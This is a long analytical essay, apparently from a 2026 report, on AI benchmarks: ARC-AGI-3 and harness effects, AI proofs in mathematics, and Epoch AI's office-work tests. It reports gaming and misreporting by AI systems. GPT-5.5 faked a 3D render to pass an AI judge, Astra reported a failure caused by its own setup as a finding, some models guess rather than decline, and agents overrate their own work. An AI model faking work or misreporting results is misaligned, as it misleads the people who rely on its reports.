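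A different method does not necessarily mean less ability. In *Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?* (2026), the blogger at Math Misery? gave Claude Fable 5.1 a maze of 90 numbers to divide into a chain of paths, each adding up to 20. The model wrote a program in C and returned a valid solution. Few people would use that method or be able to solve the maze in their heads. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately ruled out code when it tested GPT-5 and other models on a smaller sliding puzzle. Ruling out code is a sensible way to study what a model can keep track of unaided, but it excludes the method a current model would probably choose.

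Writing code doesn't remove every weakness. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) notes that when a model misreads a problem and writes a program based on that misreading, the computer carries out the wrong solution exactly as written. A program that subtracts the five small kiwis will still output 185.

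## ARC-AGI-3, a gap that closed within six months

François Chollet designed the ARC benchmarks to be easy for people and hard for AI by using problems unlike those in models' training data. He co-founded the ARC Prize foundation, which launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Untrained people could solve its games, but every leading AI model scored below 1%. In September, a model scored 99.9%.

The earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use static puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. By July 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize suspected that models had in effect trained for these tests. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think using the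 puzzles' usual number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had not mentioned it. ARC Prize therefore kept most of ARC-AGI-3 secret and made the secret part unlike the public part.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and acts using a few keys and sometimes a mouse click. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. In cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to copy a pattern shown in the corner. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter. Each has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that shows how the game works, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of the world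 would help little.

ARC Prize tested the games on 458 members of the public in San Francisco, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Participants had one attempt at each game and earned about $130 a session plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard.

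The figure of 100% describes what a group of people can do between them, which is a much higher standard than what a typical person can do. On the public games, which are easier than the secret ones, testers finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

### Scoring by the number of moves

ARC Prize wanted to measure how efficiently a player learns, so it counts moves. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, then

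level score = (h / a)²

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions:

| Actions taken by the AI | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

Squaring heavily penalizes trial and error. Without squaring, an AI that needed ten times as many actions as a person would still score 10%. The bottom row is ARC Prize's own example, but it can't occur on the official leaderboard. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so a model that needed 100 actions would score zero.

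Later levels also count for more. In a game with six levels, the first is worth 1/21 of the score and the last 6/21. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can make up for a slightly inefficient level elsewhere in the same game. Only moves in the game count, so a model isn't penalized for thinking longer before each one.

The human baseline has changed since the launch, which makes the press coverage confusing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the March baseline, which was the second-best of ten first-time players. In April ARC Prize replaced this with the median player on each level. One reason was that an unlucky early choice in at least one game could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by one excellent run partly measured luck. ARC Prize estimated that the new baseline and a change to the bonus together raised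 scores by only about half a percentage point.

The median is also a tougher standard than it sounds, because it covers only the players who completed the level. Two of the 14 players completed the last level of bp35, and ARC Prize's rule uses the slower one's result as the baseline, which makes the baseline the second-best result of all 14. On the last level of r11l, the baseline is the sixth-best result of ten. Most people would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester at 48% on the public games.

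### Why the first models failed

At launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 came last with 0.00%. After the April revision, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. The order hardly matters when scores are this low, because a model would get about 0.5% if it completed the first level of six of the test's 55 games as efficiently as a person and completed nothing else.

In May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 replays of the models' games to find out what had gone wrong.

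Most often, a model identified what a key did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth action that the bucket could turn and dip, but it never combined the two actions to copy the pattern. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its actions on rules that didn't apply.

A model could even complete a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken hypothesis that clicking teleported its character, because the level could be completed despite that error. The next level required pushing shapes into place, and Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets. Bhatia's sliding-puzzle model likewise did well until a situation required something it had not learned. But people found ka59 hard too. Only three of the ten testers finished it, and three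 never completed the first level.

### How much of the gap was in the harness

Scores then rose quickly. These are the official results on secret games, all with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software around the model):

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| June | Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
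| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

OpenAI was puzzled by the 7.8% score because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. It found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

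OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The average tester scored 48%, so the harness explained only part of the gap. The result also didn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol played better than Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the harder, secret games.

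ARC Prize had a good reason to keep its harness simple. Designers can build their own understanding of the games into a harness, and the score then partly measures the designer. The *ARC-AGI-3* report cites a Duke University harness that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize takes this as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The evidence is rather mixed, because neither game was among the three that the harness builders had worked with, so the harness evidently helped with one unfamiliar game.

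Models scored much higher with later harnesses. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Opus 4.8 reached 99% on the public games, with Fable 5 replaying the ones Opus did badly on. Opus 4.8's official score on the secret games had been 1.5%. The public games are easier, and the researchers designed the method with them in mind. But the method did not change the models' weights, so the models must already have had much of the necessary ability by July, and the standard harness wasn't bringing it out.

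Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that harnesses made for the benchmark are still not allowed, but that general settings any customer can use are fair, as long as testers report them along with the cost. That seems right for a comparison with people, who keep their train of thought between moves. There is still a case for giving all models the same simple harness when comparing them with one another.

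### GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize therefore tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. Its new Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for several levels of reasoning effort, including these (with costs rounded):

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
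| Max | 62.7% for $26,100 | 98.6% for $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,700 | 99.9% for $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,200 | 98.0% for $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,800 | 96.7% for $23,500 |

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and changing the harness added another 37. TNW's headline overstates the harness's effect, since similar settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, and on easier games. But the bottom row of the table shows that Astra did far better in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. For this model, keeping track of the game seems to have mattered much more than thinking hard about each move.

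The better results were also cheaper, presumably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things. They were still expensive compared with human testers. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, or roughly $35 for each game completed, including the bonus, if they succeed 42% of the time.

In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Given that margin, it would probably also have beaten the original baseline, the second-best player, on many levels. Some of the margin may come from how ARC Prize ran the human tests. It paid people to complete games, not to save moves, so they had little reason to avoid extra key presses. A model can think at length before each move without lowering its score.

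Even Astra's 62.7% was probably better than most testers would have managed, since it was above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester and was on harder games. Whether people still led in September under the standard harness depends on the baseline, because Astra had passed the average tester but not the median of those who finished each level.

### The notation Astra used

Astra kept notes as it played, and ARC Prize was struck by how precise and compact they were. In s5i5, a game in which the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured parts, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The first number in each step is a colour and the second is a length. Another note, "rotate=(49,18)", records where to click to rotate something. In a different game, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

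Nobody had given Astra this shorthand, but it wasn't entirely new. Opus 5 had already translated games into algebraic notation in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. When ARC Prize also let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others for combat and for predicting where the patrols would go.

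In May, Opus 4.7 had noticed that a key rotated the bucket but never made that into a rule it could plan with, whereas Astra wrote down the rules in these notes and planned from them. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed this as a vindication of a long campaign for AI that builds explicit models of the world, but said the main question was how robust the ability is.

### ARC Prize's failed expectation

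Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing more actions than humans, since even an AI that completed a game might take far more moves than a person to explore it. The results of a 2025 preview contest supported this expectation. The two best programs tried as many different moves as they could in the hope of finding a win by chance, and the better one scored 12.58%.

ARC Prize says this is still true of programs that rely on brute force. The leading language models' results were nearly all-or-nothing. Once a model has learned how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a person. This fits the suggestion from the debate over Moravec's paradox that machines are only briefly comparable to people at any one task.

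ARC Prize was in an unusually good position to make this forecast. It had designed the games, watched hundreds of people play them and studied early AI attempts. It had picked action efficiency because it considered learning from little experience central to intelligence. It was right that the models of early 2026 were bad at this, but it could infer very little from that about how long they would stay bad.

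### What Astra's score leaves open

The reason the gap closed is harder to establish. ARC-AGI-3 was a famous test with $2 million in prize money, so developers had good reason to want a high score. They could have generated thousands of similar games and trained on them, as ARC Prize believes happened, by accident or design, with its earlier puzzles. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorizing them, but not from practising on similar ones. If Astra's improvement came from such practice, it shows that developers can close a gap quickly once someone has identified it and built a test for it. If it came from general progress, gaps that nobody is working on may be closing too, which would be much better evidence that AI will end up with every human ability. The steady rise across models from two rival companies fits either explanation.

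The games also cover only a small part of human learning. Each has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize itself says that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that it is not claiming Astra is AGI. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Astra had to remember what it learned only until the end of a game, so its score is little evidence about how well it stores long-term memories, which was GPT-5's weakest domain.

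### Later models and ARC-AGI-4

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using the adapter, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, behind Fable 5.2's 81.2%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. Much of the difference between harnesses therefore remains in the newest models, but people's lead is disappearing with the standard harness too.

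Much smaller systems are not far behind. ARC Prize's annual contest requires programs to run offline on limited hardware, and this year's winner on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard using a freely available model, a single graphics card and nine hours of computing. It learned each game by testing guesses with a few moves at a time and saving confirmed and rejected rules to files. Frieder attributes the result to many separate choices in design and training rather than to any one idea. Contest entries can be built specially for the benchmark, so their scores are better evidence of what targeted work can do than of general ability.

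ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. Each benchmark in the series is designed to test what AI still can't do, so low scores at launch would show that a gap exists. But the gap on ARC-AGI-3 closed within six months, so this one might not last either. Low scores would be less surprising than ARC Prize failing to find any tasks that ordinary people can do and AI can't.

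## The same models at mathematics and at office work

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems in mathematics. In the same months, Epoch AI gave leading public models ordinary office tasks from its own staff's work, and the models completed none of them to the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Mathematics in autumn 2026

In late October OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps, and cleverer methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of n. The refutation shows that this fraction can be as small as one likes, whereas the hypothesis was that it could never go below some fixed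 limit.

OpenAI also supplied the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input ten days before OpenAI's release.

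On December 4 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any space matching the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously (without tearing) also matches it smoothly (without creases). GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that six papers construct exceptions and that a Lean proof confirms the main result. People still have to read the formal statement, because Lean can't confirm that it means what mathematicians intended.

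The public can't use the internal models, and nobody has published tests of them on office work. A fair comparison needs a model that outsiders have tried at both mathematics and office work, such as GPT-6 Astra. Astra's discoveries are more modest than those of the internal models. For over a decade, the best result on close pairs of prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann lowered this to 240, and Astra then helped to lower it to 186, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, which had stood for more than 80 years. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that another public model, Claude Fable 5.2, solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

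Astra's benchmark scores are close to perfect. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check, up from 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave it 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. It got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but the mistakes were in the human solutions.

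These were well-defined questions that somebody else had chosen. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and the other signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. A Lean proof can be correct without anyone understanding it, though the simpler proofs that followed the 3-SAT result suggest that people's understanding can sometimes catch up quickly. Still, choosing a good question and explaining why a theorem is true are separate abilities from proving it, and neither FrontierMath nor TheoPhysEval tests them.

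### Epoch AI's own work as a test

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes Epoch AI's first attempt to automate its work, in February 2026, when the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks. Claude Code rebuilt a web page for an economic model with over forty parameters, but many of the page's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article that was still full of small errors after about forty comments from Ho. ChatGPT Atlas was asked to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a dull task that takes a person about two hours. It copied the main text to one of them and made up the footnotes. Ho gave AI no more than a 10% chance of doing any of these tasks properly by the end of the year.

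The October test was larger. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each got 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

The score was the share of Epoch AI's requirements for an employee's work that the model's work met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. If a person had submitted any of this work, an editor would have rejected it or asked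 for changes.

Astra's pilot experiment shows the kind of mistake that lowered the scores. Astra set the token budget, the limit on how much text each AI model it was testing could produce, too low. In 22% of runs the model ran out before giving an answer, and Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The arithmetic was easy and Astra had all the data, but it did not check whether its own setup might have caused such a strange result, which a careful researcher would do almost automatically. The mistake resembles the one in the chess practice web page that Claude and other models had written, where the code ran but some of the positions could not occur in a legal game.

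Epoch AI tested newer models in November, and Hong reports that again none of six models met the employee standard on any task:

| Developer | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1: 65% | Claude Fable 5.2: 82% |

The two November models score about the same on Epoch AI's overall capabilities index, so the index did not show their 17-point difference at office work. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not as well as an employee.

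No model passed a single task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing every task in the test, no matter how much of the job they take over. It is more telling that the staff regularly do the remaining tasks.

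The employee standard is also demanding. Most adults could not design a pilot experiment on language models, and many would do worse than Astra. The results therefore show that AI lacks some abilities of typical experts, but not that it lacks abilities of the median adult. AI also looks further behind when the work has to be better. Fortune (2026) reports that in an MIT study, models of late 2025 produced "minimally sufficient" work (7 on the researchers' scale) on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of producing "superior" work (a 9) never exceeded 50%.

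Here is how GPT-6 Astra did on several tests:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval (physics calculations) | 98% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | 65% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% |

The percentages alone are weak evidence, since a test can be made as hard as its designers like. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), for example, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12% when the test came out. The contrast is striking because very few people could solve the problems in the top two rows, while Epoch AI's employees do the work in the fourth row for a living.

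Rankings also vary from one work test to another. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx in late November despite being weak at software engineering. It was well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's tasks. ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the AI has to follow the organization's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). An employer would therefore learn little from a model's rank at one job about how it will do at another.

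### Ethan Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, who had coined "Jagged AGI" the year before, tried Fable 5.2 before its public launch and gave it much more freedom than Epoch AI did. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this, but Fable worked out how to do it from the code of the keyboard's two control apps. On its first attempt, it produced six playable games, including one about cracking a safe with the keyboard's knob.

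Mollick also told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter to tell equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments for the first issues, and estimated the chance of success at 20 to 40%. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped the trial too early to show whether Fable could run the business.

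The most revealing task was to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. Fable built a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list. Mollick checked it, partly with other AIs, and found no major errors. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", a fifteen-week course with tests. After Mollick complained, Fable produced a children's game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident interpretations of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable noticed none of these problems itself, though each took only minutes to fix once Mollick pointed it out.

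Mollick isn't sure whether this was a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste or a failure to say clearly what was wanted. His doubt is fair, because a human designer would also have needed some direction. He concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, if AGI means being as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. These are one person's impressions, with no scoring system. But people at work usually get comments on a first draft, so Mollick's trials were more realistic in that respect than Epoch AI's single attempts.

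### Training with answers a computer can check

The leading explanation for the difference is feedback, as in Narayanan's account of Moravec's paradox. A computer can check a mathematical answer, but a person has to judge whether a chart is clear, so verifiable rewards are much easier to get in mathematics.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and two of them are right. In a widely used method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the training program gives each attempt a weight:

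weight = (r − m) / s

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of r over all 16 attempts. With m at 0.125 and s at 0.33, each right attempt gets a weight of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. The program adjusts the network to make the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these weights. Nobody has to know why the two right attempts worked, or write a model solution. Over many problems, this strengthens the habits that tend to produce right answers. If all 16 attempts fail, r always equals m and the network doesn't change, so developers need problems that the model can sometimes solve.

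The same method works with any score, but a score for a newsletter article has to come from a judge. If each judge can tell the better of two drafts 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote needs about 65 judges to be right 95% of the time. That is expensive when the judges are people. A more serious problem is that judges often make the same mistakes. If most of them are too impressed by polish, adding more judges won't help, and training will teach the model to produce polished writing.

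Using an AI as the judge is cheaper, but there is good evidence that it makes this kind of mistake. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and web apps, and people decide whether a client would accept the results. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace these people with an AI judge. The designers tuned the judge until it matched human verdicts on older models, and then tried it on newer ones:

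| Model | Projects accepted by people | Projects accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model and render a bathroom. It made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to fake an attractive render. To detect this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, which takes the same computer skills that the AI workers lack. A model trained on this judge's scores could raise its own score by faking more pictures. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, but a rough ranking of whole models is a much weaker signal than a proof checker's verdict on every attempt.

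Verifiable rewards could also explain why models seem original in mathematics but not in Epoch AI's research tasks. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. A system with a checker can try many odd ideas and keep the one that works. When it plans an experiment, it can't tell straight away which odd idea is good, so a familiar idea is safer.

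### How often models guess

Automatic rewards can also train a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model never loses by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero only if p is above c/(1 + c). With c = 1 the model should guess only when it is more than 50% sure, and with c = 3, only when it is more than 75% sure.

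The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

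These rates count wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. If two models each fail to answer 40 questions out of 100 correctly, the one with a 59% rate gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer the other 16, while the one with a 4% rate gives about two wrong answers. A checker can throw out a wrong answer in mathematics, but in an office somebody may well put it in a report.

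Such large differences between leading models suggest that guessing depends a good deal on how developers train them, though companies haven't said whether rewards like the ones above are responsible. Gemini 4 Argon is a leading model and guesses less often, so OpenAI and Anthropic should find this gap easier to close than one that no developer has closed.

### Missing context, memory and developers' priorities

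A lack of context can't explain most of the office-work failures described here, although it is a common explanation. A model may not know what an employee knows about the organization, its readers and what the manager likes. Ho thought that this had held back Claude's February article. Developers of work benchmarks try to remove the problem. For the Remote Labor Index, reviewers checked that each project's instructions and materials were complete, according to Epoch AI, and the best agent still failed on more than four-fifths of the projects. In October, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. Astra had all the information about its pilot experiment, since it had set the token budget itself. Context probably matters more in ordinary jobs than in these tests.

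Lack of memory is a more plausible cause of some of them. An employee who gets a chart back with corrections will usually do better next time, while a model's weights stay the same after each task. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, and reported that they struggle to do so. The effect of OpenAI's memory settings on ARC-AGI-3 results also shows how much worse a model can do when it forgets its own reasoning.

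Within one task, though, models now remember a lot. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of finding one of eight similar passages in texts of up to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% in texts twice as long. OpenAI's programming tool Codex also lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work when its context window is full. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that take people longer, which suggests that keeping track of a long job isn't the main obstacle. Limited memory may explain why a model doesn't pick up an organization's taste over several months, but not why it misreads an experiment it has just run.

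The third possibility is that developers care more about other things. Ho compares about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States, with a median pay of $133,000, to 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay makes the market for programming roughly nine times as large. But money can't explain the emphasis on mathematics, which employs few people. Prestige and the ease of checking answers explain it better. Developers' priorities therefore depend partly on what they can measure, so it is hard to separate the effect of priorities from the effect of easy measurement.

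One way to separate them is to look at tasks that a computer can check but that developers have little reason to train on. The card game Slay the Spire is probably one, since the program records whether the player won. GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, it wins 17% and the best model wins 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%, according to Mantell and Stewart. Astra also scored only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming benchmark graded by automatic tests. An automatic check makes intensive practice possible, but someone still has to pay for that practice, so the check doesn't guarantee that AI will be better than people.

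There is also some evidence that subjective work isn't always harder for AI. In HRD America's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, a researcher named Sehwag explains that models trained on huge numbers of images can make attractive pictures that win over human judges, but that this doesn't carry over to complex work that has to meet a specification. For example, Fable 5's design for an engagement ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were still crude. A client could check most of the dimensions in such a brief with a ruler. These projects seem to be difficult because many details have to be right at once, and a computer could check some of them if developers wrote the tests.

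The account based on checking still seems the best of the four, because it explains both the fast progress in mathematics and the models' failure to notice flaws in their own work. It works better as a theory of which tasks developers can train models on cheaply than as a rule for which tasks AI can and can't do.

### Whether the gap is growing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Their paper *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) announces a programme of tests to track it, including one of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. Kapoor and his colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to repeat the tests with better models.

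Models are getting better at open-ended work too. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard, and within about eight months Fable 5 reached 15.8%. The model doesn't account for all of this gain, because the newer agents also had better software around them, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticize the work before they handed it in. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the default $50, because it costs more to run. But Opus 4.8, with the default budget and the same kind of software, scored 8.3%, so Fable 5 is probably a better model.

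The Center for AI Safety found that working agents tend to overrate what they have produced, and that they do better when another agent, acting as a critic, examines the files and sends the work back. The critic partly supplies the judgment that Astra and Fable lacked. But it helps only with flaws it can detect, and AI judges have the weaknesses described above.

Nielsen (2026), in *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?*, offers a different reading of the gap, based on the design and testing of user interfaces. On this view, AI improves just as fast at work that is hard to verify, but starts later. The two readings are harder to tell apart than they look. Take two imaginary kinds of task on which AI's score follows the same S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), except that open-ended tasks are four units of time behind:

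| Time | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0% | 12 |
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 48 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 76 |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| 6 | 100% | 88% | 12 |

The gap grows and then shrinks, even though open-ended work follows exactly the same path. Someone who measured the gap only up to time 2 would see it growing and could not tell whether it would last. The late 2026 scores of 98% on FrontierMath and 16% on freelance projects look a lot like the middle row, but they would look much the same if progress on open-ended work were about to stall.

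Nielsen's claim of equal speed is also a generalization from one profession, and the latest results don't clearly support it. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's internal score for design tasks rose only from 47.4% to 50.0%, while its score for data science rose from 30.5% to 40.9%. The AutomationBench score rose from 18.1% to 41.4% after what OpenAI describes as targeted training for professional environments. The score for reading printed string quartets, an obscure skill that a computer can grade note by note, rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

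Epoch AI's two rounds of tests give mixed evidence. If the tasks and grading stayed comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which is very fast for work that includes graphic design and research planning. OpenAI's best score stayed at 65%. Both companies had strong reasons to improve their models at office work, so the difference probably comes from how they trained them.

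## The claims of September 2026 that AGI had arrived

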